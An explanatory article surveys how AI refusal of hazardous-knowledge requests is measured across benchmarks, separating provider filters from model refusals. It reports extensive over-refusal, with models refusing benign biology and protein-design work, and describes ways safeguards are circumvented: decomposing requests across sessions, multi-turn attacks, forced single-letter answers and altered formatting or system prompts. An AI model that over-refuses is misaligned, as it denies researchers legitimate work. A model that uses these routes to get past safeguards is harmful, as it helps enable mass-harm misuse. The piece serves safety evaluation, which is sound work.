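# Do language models refuse hazardous-knowledge requests made in several steps as they refuse direct ones?

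## What a refusal test measures and how a request can be divided

The companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, train them to refuse certain requests. They most want to withhold hazardous knowledge, which is information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry, nuclear science and computer security. To check whether the training worked, testers send a model requests that it should refuse and calculate the refusal rate, the share that it does refuse.

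Most refusal tests send one message that openly asks for something harmful and check the one reply. Someone with bad intentions may instead split the request into parts or keep asking after the first refusal. We can't tell from a high refusal rate on direct requests how a model would respond in either case.

It is hard to decide what a model should refuse, even when the questions are direct, because much of biology and computer security is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work isolating toxic components of snake venom.

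A model that declined every request near these subjects would score perfectly on a refusal test but be useless to a virologist. Users do encounter refusals of legitimate requests, which are called over-refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and handed them to a less capable model. In August 2026 it retuned the filter, which cut these handovers by about 85% in its own testing, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. A refusal rate therefore means little without the refusal rate for harmless requests. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers both kinds of request for cybersecurity. The model complied with 6.9% of dual-use requests and refused 0.0% of benign ones.

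### What a model knows and what it will say

Some tests measure whether a model has dangerous knowledge, and others measure whether it will provide that knowledge. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse, and results from the WMDP benchmark can be misread in this way.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous ones would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. Green is general science that a model should keep, red is information that leads straight to a weapon,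 and yellow is the knowledge between them, including precursors and components of red information and topics closely related to it. WMDP tests only yellow knowledge, assuming that a model that does badly on it will also lack red knowledge.

Li and colleagues counted whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable as its answer, so the score doesn't show whether the model would have refused. This suited their purpose, which was to measure knowledge and to test "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a finished model. Their own unlearning method lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. They caution that although a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, one with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a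 weapon requires. It may also refuse when someone asks for help.

Company reports now give separate figures for a model's knowledge and its refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that, before xAI applied its safeguards, the model scored 91% on the biology questions, against a human baseline of 61%, and 90% on chemistry, against 43%. Its successor, Grok 4.6, scored 90.0% on the biology questions, also without safeguards, and xAI recorded a 100% refusal rate on a separate internal suite of dangerous biology requests. These two results are consistent because the model has the knowledge but withholds it, at least when asked in the ways that suite tests.

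Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models with strong safety training, answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. They attribute this to the questions' content, which is related to misuse but isn't misuse itself, and answering the questions breaks no company policy. Questions that no model refuses can't show whether a safeguard works, so Brown and colleagues wrote more dangerous ones.

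A second, more recent explanation is that the multiple-choice format itself may lower refusals. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They removed the answer options from all 3,668 questions and reworded the 830 that made no sense without them. They gave both versions to two open models of about eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They ran each open question ten times on Llama and eight times on Qwen, and counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases.

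Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 open-ended replies (about 10%), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). In the multiple-choice version, both models almost never refused, even on the questions that Llama refused most of the time in open-ended form. Llama also got those questions right about as often as the rest, so it had the knowledge, and the format determined whether it gave an answer.

Epifantsev and colleagues then tested which part of the multiple-choice prompt reduced refusals. They picked 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly by letter, and measured the probability that its reply would start with the word "I". This is cruder than reading the reply but works reasonably well, since "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. The probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. It fell to about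 0.05 when the researchers added an instruction to reply with only a letter, but stayed between 0.34 and 0.52 when they instead added a sentence announcing a multiple-choice question. The instruction to reply with only a letter therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the options for little of it.

The researchers also traced this inside the models, which process text through a stack of layers. Llama chooses a letter abruptly, between layers 15 and 18, while in open replies its tendency to refuse builds up slowly from about layer 11. This suggests that Llama chooses a letter before the tendency to refuse has fully built up. To test for a causal link, they disabled the ten components that contribute most to choosing a letter, and Llama's refusal probability rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random components in the same layers had no such effect. The increase was small,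 and Qwen did not show it.

The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain most of the 99.9%. Llama also answered about nine in ten questions when it had no letters to choose from, which fits the view of Brown and colleagues that most of the questions are too mild to refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 90% of the more dangerous questions that they wrote, which were multiple-choice too. Two eight-billion-parameter models are weak evidence about the largest ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did find an effect in the same direction when it compared the two formats on 220 matched items across five models. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the models gave safe answers 94.3% of the time by letter and 99.2% in their own words. Some of that gap may come from the grading, because a language model marked the open answers. A test of refusal should let the model write a free reply,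 and a WMDP score should be treated as a measure of knowledge.

### Where a refusal comes from

Either the model or a filter, usually a smaller AI system trained to sort text, can stop a request to a commercial chatbot. A filter may block the message before the model answers, the model may decline in its own words, or a filter on the output may cut the answer off. A model refusal is the model's own decision to decline, and a provider block is a stop by either filter. Google's *Safety settings*, part of the documentation for its Gemini models, describes filters on both input and output. If one blocks the user's message or the model's response, the user receives an error and none of the blocked text. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a filter can act before the first word of the answer or partway through it.

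The model and its input filter have different error rates. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 5% or 7% of policy-violating requests, depending on the version, while the filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added adversarial text, the filter missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry ones. These figures don't show how often a request would get past both layers, because xAI measured the two on different sets of requests. Multiplying the 3% and 7% rates gives about 0.2%, but this assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. A request that gets past the filter because it appears harmless has a fair chance of getting past the model for the same reason.

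Testers also have to know which layer acted simply to count properly. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* states that a filter's stop arrives as a special code and the model's own refusal as ordinary text, whereas Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that both arrive with the same code. A filter that acts early may return an empty reply, and a tester who searches for phrases like "I cannot" would find nothing there to count. (This doesn't affect the Llama and Qwen figures, which concern the models' own text.)

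A refusal test can also attribute an answer to the wrong model. If a developer has switched on Anthropic's automatic fallback, a second model may answer a request that the filter on the first model blocked, and a careless tally would attribute that answer to the first model. The error compounds in a long conversation because Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over and sends later messages straight to that model. A test of whether Fable 5 keeps refusing could therefore be testing the second model from the second message onwards.

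### Four ways of asking

Suppose that a company had, for reasons of its own, trained a model never to help with surprise parties.

A direct request is a single message that openly asks for the forbidden thing, such as "Help me plan a surprise party for my friend Maya." Some papers call this "overt" or "monolithic".

A procedural request asks for steps that someone could carry out, such as a timetable for a surprise party with a job for each guest. A question about why people enjoy surprise parties asks only for an explanation. "Procedural" describes the kind of answer the user wants, so a request can be both procedural and direct. Testers record whether a request is procedural because instructions usually help a person more than background does.

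The user could also spread the request over several messages in one conversation. They might ask which restaurants seat twenty, then about cakes, then for an excuse to get a friend across town by seven. Each message looks ordinary on its own, but the earlier ones remain in the model's context, so by the third it has enough information to infer that the user is planning a surprise party.

Finally, the user could spread the request over separate sessions, asking each of the same three questions in a fresh chat. The model answering the cake question then has only that question to go on, and so does any filter that reads one exchange at a time. Better refusal training would not help much, because plenty of people ask about cakes and nearly all of them should get an answer. Only the company can connect the three questions, by tracking what each account has asked. A safeguard that judges a user's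 requests as a series is called a stateful defence.

A decomposed request is a harmful goal divided into smaller requests that each look harmless alone, whether they are made in one chat or several. A user may instead openly repeat a request that the model has refused. Persistence is whether the model keeps refusing as that conversation continues, and researchers score it separately.

Most widely used safety benchmarks before 2025 were single-turn, meaning one message and one reply. A typical example is Do-Not-Answer, from 2023. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page, it put 939 prompts directly to six models, and harmful replies ranged from 0.3% for Llama 2 to 9.1% for ChatGLM2. Many of the prompts had nothing to do with mass harm, and some replies combined refusal with help. When asked about a drink-driving charge, for example, GPT-4 first declined and then listed sensible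 legal steps. Multi-turn tests, which use several exchanges, also existed before 2025. Microsoft researchers published Crescendo, a well-known multi-turn attack, in 2024.

Company reports used single-turn tests for longer. In April 2026, xAI still measured Grok 4.20's chat refusals with several thousand single-turn requests in six languages, and reported a compliance rate of 0.00, to two decimal places. The same model complied with 30% of the openly malicious tasks it was given to carry out as an agent. By August, xAI had added multi-turn and other long attacks to its tests, and Grok 4.6 gave disallowed help in 1.0% of them.

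## Direct questions graded by biological risk

Two benchmarks from 2026, BioTIER and RefusalBench, test how models respond to direct biology requests. Both sort their prompts by how dangerous an answer would be, so we can check whether a model refuses more as the danger rises. In both, the most cautious models refuse nearly all of the most dangerous requests, while several well-known models refuse almost none of them.

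### Three levels of risk in BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts 542 prompts into three sets. The 249 prompts in the Catastrophe Avoidance set ask for the small part of biology that would matter most to someone planning mass harm, and the team thinks models should refuse them for everyone except vetted safety testers. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and the team thinks models should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them.

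The harmless set has six prompts on each of 24 subjects. Fourteen of the subjects are ordinary biology, such as immunology. The other ten are risky subjects, such as the diplomatic history of biological weapons, but the questions about them are harmless. The prompts on these ten subjects show whether a model can distinguish dangerous questions from safe ones on the same subject.

Fifteen experts with PhDs in virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. The team then looked for gaps in coverage and wrote more prompts to fill them. They varied the length, tone and level of expertise so that a model couldn't score well just by reacting to alarming words. Some prompts therefore state their purpose less openly than others, but each is a complete request in one message. (BioSecBench-Refusal,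 by contrast, hides the hazard inside a research task.)

Between April and June 2026, the team sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. A reply counted as a refusal if the provider's software returned a code for a refusal or for blocked content. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained the specific information requested. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, but general information in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal. An empty reply also counted as a refusal unless the model's reasoning was available, in which case the voters graded the reasoning. The three voters agreed on about 96% of the replies.

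This method catches the empty replies that a phrase search would miss, but it also means that a BioTIER score combines model refusals and provider blocks. Marshall and colleagues treat the share of prompts answered as an upper limit on the information a user could get, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

### Refusal rates across 52 models

On the 398 prompts that models shouldn't answer for ordinary users, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%. Grok 4.20 refused 80.2%, GPT-5.5 67.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.5%. Among open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%. Three Mistral models refused 9% or 10%.

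Refusal rates could differ as much between models from one company as between models from rival companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the questions, less than half the rate of the larger Claude models. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic putting its strongest protections on its most capable models. This is defensible because a weaker model can offer less help, but it means that we can't infer a company's policy from one model.

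Over-refusal was much rarer. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. The other highly cautious Claude models answered between 86% and 90%.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a plain-language account of the results, attributes these over-refusals to misjudgements of prompts near the boundary of risk. The counts by subject mostly support this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 boundary prompts (38%) and 10 of the other 84 (12%), counting a prompt as refused if the model refused it in at least seven of ten tries. Still, 12% is high for ordinary biology, and the model refused half of the harmless prompts about protein engineering.

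Only 10 of the 398 dangerous prompts were refused by all 52 models in at least seven of ten tries, and only four were refused by all models in every try. Nine of those 10 prompts came from the catastrophe set. The low count mostly reflects the least cautious model, rather than near-total disagreement about what is dangerous. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the prompts, so all 52 models could have refused at most 19.

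Results on one subject in the catastrophe set, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety, are better evidence of a shared weakness. Of the 52 models, 36 answered every prompt on this subject, and even the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused only half. The four most cautious models wrongly answered between 14 and 24 prompts each, and more than 40% of those mistakes were on this subject. A model with an overall refusal rate of 96% can therefore still have a serious gap in one subject.

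The scores also changed within weeks. On 2 July the team re-ran four models, with the same prompts and grading as in May:

| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

None of Gemini's refusals came from a provider block in May, but almost all of them did in July. Google had changed the safeguards around the model without changing its name. The new block raised refusals by 28 points with little effect on legitimate users, since all four models answered nearly the same share of harmless prompts as before. Because safeguards can change in this way and the team tested the 52 models on different days, small differences in their ranking are not very meaningful.

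### When companies draw the line in different places

A refusal by one company's model may protect nobody if another company's model answers the same question, a problem Marshall and colleagues call "model shopping". They counted each of the 398 prompts as answered if at least one model refused it in six or fewer of ten tries. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 95.2% of the prompts, and adding other models raised the total to at most 97.5%.

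So the differences between policies matter mainly because some models refuse very little, but the more cautious models also refuse somewhat different questions from one another. The four cautious models that the team re-ran in July would together have answered about 60% of the dangerous prompts. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 alongside GPT-5.5 gave 9.3% more answers than GPT-5.5 alone, while Claude Opus 4.8 added none.

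How much this undermines a strict policy depends on how capable the permissive models are. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are available. This conclusion seems too strong for the evidence, because BioTIER did not measure whether DeepSeek-V3.1's answers would help anyone. A refusal by the most capable model also still withholds help that no other model can give, though only until other models catch up.

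Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum set of requests that every model refuses, but they acknowledge that uniform rules could produce uniform blind spots. The subject that 36 models answered in full suggests that developers can share a blind spot even without shared rules.

### The same task with three kinds of protein

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite concern, that refusals obstruct legitimate science. Researchers now use language models to run protein-design programs in sequence, and one refusal can stop the whole sequence.

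The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 matched sets. Each set has three versions of the same protein-design task, which differ in the protein used. The benign version uses a human protein with no security concerns. The borderline version uses a protein from a germ that needs high-level laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use version uses a toxin, or a protein from an organism that needs the highest containment or that the US government regulates as especially dangerous. Since the task stays the same, a difference in refusals within a set should come from the protein.

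The team sent each prompt five times to 19 models in May 2026. Three language models from companies that had no model in the test sorted the replies into full help, partial help, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no real response. They did this for every tested model except one that the team added later. Across all the tested models, 20.0% of benign prompts were refused, compared with 33.6% of borderline prompts and 41.8% of dual-use prompts.

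Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Neither is a good result, because the prompts include both requests that a model should answer and requests that call for caution. Kimi refused 91.5% of the benign prompts. Even the dual-use prompts don't clearly warrant refusal, since they have a legitimate research purpose. For example, people developing a treatment for a toxin have to work with the toxin.

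Some replies are also hard to count as either refusals or answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of dual-use prompts but gave partial help, with caveats or omissions, on another 64.3%. Nine of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues classed as frontier models refused fewer than half of these prompts and partly helped with at least a tenth. The team did not grade how useful the partial help was, so it could be anything from a complete method with a disclaimer to harmless background information.

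### Fifteen prompts that any model should refuse

A low refusal rate on these tasks might come from good judgement or from having no safeguards at all. To separate the two, the team wrote 15 further prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. Each had to meet five criteria:

1. The protein already counts as high-risk under the rules for the dual-use prompts.
2. The user explicitly wants to enhance a harmful property.
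3. The user wants procedural or otherwise actionable output, and not just an explanation.
4. The prompt gives no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose.
5. The request is specific enough that independent experts would agree a model should refuse it.

These prompts differ from the dual-use prompts mainly in the fourth criterion, because the dual-use prompts give a legitimate purpose. The third criterion makes the requests procedural as well as direct. The team has kept the prompts' wording private.

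They sent each of the 15 prompts five times, making 75 attempts per model, and expected a sound model to refuse at least 95%. Seven models refused all 75, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72, or 96%. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one attempt, or 1.3%. The other eight refused between 9.3% and 89.3%, so 11 of the 19 models fell short of 95%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B both refused less than 8% of the 141 matched prompts used for the main scores, but these results show that Gemini recognised the clearly dangerous requests and Llama almost never did.

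The team graded the 15 prompts by searching the first 600 characters of each reply for refusal phrases, a cruder method than the language-model judges used in the main test. On a sample of 150 prompts from the main test, the search agreed with the judges 97.3% of the time, and its only errors were missed refusals. It may have missed more for some models. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of dual-use prompts but apparently only 10.7% of the 15 more dangerous ones. About a third of its dual-use refusals were indirect: it changed the subject or answered an altered version of the question. A phrase search could easily overlook such refusals. Missed refusals are less likely to explain the three near-zero scores, because those models refused almost nothing in the main test either.

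### Youden's J

Youden's J, a statistic that doctors also use to assess diagnostic tests, combines the refusal rates on dangerous and benign prompts into a single score:

J = refusal rate on clearly dangerous prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

Take two models that both refuse 95% of dangerous prompts. One refuses 3% of benign prompts and the other refuses 91%.

- 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92
- 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04

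Both models refuse 95 of 100 dangerous prompts, but one refuses 3 of 100 benign prompts and the other refuses 91, so they make 8 and 96 mistakes in total. J is 1 for a model that gets everything right and 0 for one that refuses everything, answers everything, or refuses at random. A negative J means the model refuses benign prompts more often than dangerous ones.

The results of Weidener and colleagues include real cases close to both of these:

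| Model | Refused, 15 dangerous prompts | Refused, benign prompts | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100.0% | 3.0% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 3.8% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 91.5% | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.01 |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor. It refused more than twice as many benign prompts, and its predecessor already refused all the dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered part of the loss. It refuses 57% of benign prompts in the live results table, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, for a J of 0.43, though two of the three judges had changed by then.

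J has its own weakness because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.7 have almost the same J, but Claude refused a third of legitimate researchers' requests, while MiniMax failed to refuse more than a quarter of the clearly dangerous ones. Someone worried about a pandemic would not regard these mistakes as equivalent. It is better to report J with the two rates it is calculated from.

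J also depends on which prompts are counted as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues mostly calculate it with the dual-use prompts in place of the 15. This lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.92 to 0.13, because the model usually helps at least partly with dual-use tasks. People disagree about whether a model should refuse those tasks, so the low score is not necessarily a fault. The 15 prompts are a fairer basis for comparison, although they are few.

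The choice of benign prompts also affects how models rank. The same subtraction on BioTIER's May figures gives Claude Opus 4.8 between 0.81 and 0.84, ahead of Grok 4.20 at about 0.76 to 0.78. On RefusalBench, Grok scores 0.97 and Claude 0.43. The most likely reason is that RefusalBench's benign prompts are all protein-design tasks, which Anthropic's safeguards often stop, while BioTIER's cover biology in general. Neither benchmark can show which model is better calibrated for every user.

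*CyberDualEval* (2026) uses the same measure for computer security under the name "refusal quality", which it defines as the rate of correct compliance plus the rate of correct refusal, minus one. For the first model in the worked example, that is 0.97 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.92 again.

### Practical and conceptual questions

A sensible policy might refuse practical questions more readily than conceptual ones, and BioTIER offers some evidence that companies differ on this.

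Marshall and colleagues had language models score each prompt from highly practical to highly conceptual. They then compared the 52 models using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways members of a group differ. The largest pattern, how often each model refused, accounted for 61% of the variation. The second, which accounted for 10%, was in which prompts each model refused, and it correlated with how practical or conceptual the prompts were (0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Claude models were at one end of this second pattern and recent OpenAI and Google models were at the other. The team interprets this to mean that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, while the others focus their refusals more on practical ones.

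This is a fairly weak result. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in that pattern, and the paper gives no separate refusal rates for practical and conceptual prompts. The analysis also covered all 542 prompts, including the harmless set, which is more conceptual than the rest. The Claude models refuse more harmless prompts than other models do, so this over-refusal may explain some of the correlation. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the harmless prompts are also shorter and the pattern had no correlation with length.

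RefusalBench has more concrete numbers, though only for Anthropic. Weidener and colleagues ranked eight kinds of task in advance by how directly someone could use the output. On harmless human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and 100% of requests to make a protein more stable. Refusal rates mostly rose with the ranking. But protocol design, which the team describes as the most procedurally detailed kind of task, had a refusal rate of only 25.0%. Anthropic's safeguards seem to depend more on what the user could make with the answer than on whether the answer is a list of steps.

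Claude's refusals may have come from a filter rather than from the model itself. All of its refusals on the 15 dangerous prompts came back as blocked content. In the main test, the judges attributed 99.8% of Claude's refusals to safety policy, which would fit a filter that returns standard messages.

### Ambiguous prompts and harmless counterparts

Many older tests of refusal include requests that some companies allow. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples requests for medical advice and for arguments supporting extreme political opinions. Suppose a test has 100 prompts and one company permits 40 of them. Its model could follow the company's rules perfectly and refuse 60%, while a stricter company's model refuses 100%. The 40-point gap would look like a difference in safety even though it came from the companies' policies.

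Dual-use prompts can also make attacks look more effective than they are. If an attack rewords a request until it is legitimate, the model may answer properly and the tester may still record a failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore restricted ClearHarm to 179 requests about weapons and malicious code that have only harmful uses. Many attacks that looked effective on older datasets were much less effective on ClearHarm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, which is a weaker basis than BioTIER's fifteen experts. ClearHarm also can't detect over-refusal because it has no harmless prompts.

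*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attempt to deal with that, paired each of 500 adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime with a harmless one on a similar subject. The similarity matters because a model needs very little discernment to refuse a question about weapons but answer one about gardening. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contained specific dangerous content. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

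FORTRESS tested 26 models released in 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1 out of 100, but also the highest over-refusal score, 21.8, against an average of 4.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 for risk and 1.4 for over-refusal. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 and 5.2, so it was only slightly riskier than Claude and refused about a quarter as many harmless prompts. If the test had used only harmful prompts, o1 would have looked worse than Claude, with no sign of this advantage. The risk scores aren't comparable with BioTIER's refusal rates, because the FORTRESS prompts use tricks to get past safeguards and the graders looked for specific content.

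### Changes in the text around the question

These scores depend on the prompt's formatting as well as the question. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) found that Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, refused 65 of 75 biology prompts with these markers and none without them.

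Only 52 of the prompts were dual-use or close to hazardous, so the model's 65 refusals must have included at least 13 of the 23 harmless ones. Two other small models also distinguished poorly between harmless and hazardous prompts. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini each refused 95% of the near-hazardous prompts, but they also refused 83% and 87% of the harmless ones, respectively. Llama 3.2 1B did better, refusing 91% of the near-hazardous prompts and 30% of the harmless ones.

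The wording of the prompts also had a large effect. Many of the original 75 prompts read like labels for a type of question. Gemma 2 2B, an older model, hedged on all 22 near-hazardous prompts and never clearly refused. When DeLeeuw gave it 100 explicit questions at the same risk level, it refused 67 and answered 33.

DeLeeuw built the project alone in a weekend, and the numbers are unstable. A separate run of Gemma 4 E2B that limited reply length produced 16 refusals out of 75. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones, whose providers normally add the markers themselves. But the drop from 65 to zero is large enough that anyone who tests an open model should state what formatting they used.

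Larger models' responses also depend on the system message, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) reports a FORTRESS safety score (100 minus the risk score) of 58.4 without the model's standard system message and 67.0 with it. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system messages, one of them blank, on five models and 36 of their prompts. The refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 points. Those of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 points, mostly because of an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Developers therefore have a good deal of control over how often those three models refuse, and a benchmark score obtained with a neutral system message may not apply to the finished product.

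## Research tasks that hide their hazard in the data

BioTIER and RefusalBench put the dangerous part of a request in a single prompt. Biologists also use models as agents, which open data files, run software and work through an analysis in several steps. The prompt may then look ordinary while the data contain something dangerous. In July 2026 LatchBio, a company that builds benchmarks for AI in biology, released BioSecBench-Refusal to test how agents respond in such cases.

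LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 107 tasks written by 14 experts in fields from virology to plant biology. Of these, 61 are routine analyses, adapted from published research, that an agent should do. The other 46 are fictional projects that it should refuse. They resemble real research, and their biosecurity hazard appears only when the agent analyses the attached data.

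LatchBio, one of the benchmark's makers, sells audits and adversarial testing to AI developers, according to its *Latch Biosecurity*, so it benefits when their safeguards seem to need work. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, LatchBio's partner on the project, has described using frontier AI for bioengineering as a daily frustration. The team clearly expected to find over-refusal, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

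### Doing the task or judging it

LatchBio presented the tasks in two ways. In its "direct" framing, the agent has to do the task. (This differs from a direct request because the message contains no openly harmful request.) In its "meta" framing, the agent only judges whether someone should accept or refuse the task on biosecurity grounds. If agents miss hazards because they are also doing the analysis, they should catch more of them in the meta framing.

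A refusal can be a provider block or the model's own decision. Wang, Xu and colleagues separated the two in *BioSecBench-Function*, a sister benchmark from the same company. They matched each agent's output against the known wording of provider blocks, then had a language model search the transcripts for refusals by the tested model.

LatchBio's combined score is the harmonic mean of two rates, weighted by the number of trials, as xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) explains:

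score = 2 × R × C / (R + C)

R is the share of hidden-hazard tasks the agent refuses, and C is the share of routine tasks it completes. An agent that refuses 90% of hidden-hazard tasks but completes only 10% of routine ones has an ordinary average of 50%, but its harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 18%. An agent that refuses every task scores zero because it completes no routine work.

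### Results across 16 configurations

The July test covered 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and structures its prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hidden-hazard tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both kinds of task.

Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards. For those configurations, Youden's J (the refusal rate on hazardous tasks minus the rate on routine ones) would be negative, which is worse than refusing at random. The gap widened from biosafety level 1 to level 3, where a higher level means a laboratory must contain the organism more strictly. There were too few level 4 tasks to tell whether the trend continued.

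Most of the refusals, in most configurations, were provider blocks. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused only 4%. When GPT-5.5 had to judge the tasks instead, under a harness called PI, the filter again blocked 40%, but the model refused another 20%. Per 100 routine tasks:

| | Asked to do the task | Asked to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the provider | 40 | 40 |
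| Refused by the model | 4 | 20 |
| Neither | 56 | 40 |
| Model's refusal rate on the 60 tasks it received | 7% | 33% |

The last row is the fairer measure of the model, since the model can't refuse a task it never receives. But it covers only about 37 tasks (60% of 61), and they aren't a random sample. The filter presumably removed the most alarming-looking tasks, so we don't know how GPT-5.5 would have handled those.

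Asking the models to judge the tasks instead of doing them had little effect on refusals of the hidden hazards. GPT-5.5 and Grok refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of them, compared with 13% when they had to do the tasks. With 46 tasks, the largest increase was from six refusals to nine. LatchBio treats the result as preliminary evidence that reasoning helps. It seems at least as likely that GPT-5.5 simply became more likely to refuse tasks of any kind, because its refusals of legitimate work rose by 16 points with the same change.

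Provider blocks have continued to dominate in newer models, at least at three of four companies. BioSecBench-Function has 111 tasks that ask agents to work out what a protein, toxin or virus does from experimental data. Several come from dual-use research, but the benchmark is a test of ability. Wang and colleagues ran every task three times on each of 22 configurations:

| Company | Attempts refused | Refusals that were provider blocks |
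|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31.4% | 99.4% |
| Anthropic | 24.6% | 100% |
| Google | 3.9% | 97.4% |
| xAI | 0.7% | 0% |

For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, then, a refusal rate on tasks like these is almost entirely a measurement of the filter.

### Does refusal follow surface wording?

Across the 16 configurations, refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio interprets this as evidence of "a single underlying trigger: surface text". The routine tasks were full of words likely to set off a safeguard, such as "pathogen". The hidden-hazard tasks were written to avoid the obvious words, but they still contained technical language that a filter might associate with dual-use work. A more sensitive filter would therefore stop more tasks of both kinds.

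The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it compares refusal rates across configurations and doesn't show which tasks each one refused or why. It could arise just because some companies are stricter than others. If three companies' filters blocked a random 10%, 40% and 70% of all biology tasks, each filter would refuse routine tasks and hidden hazards at about the same rate. The correlation between the two rates would then be close to perfect, even though no filter responded to the wording. The 16 configurations also aren't 16 independent cases, because the same model can appear under more than one harness.

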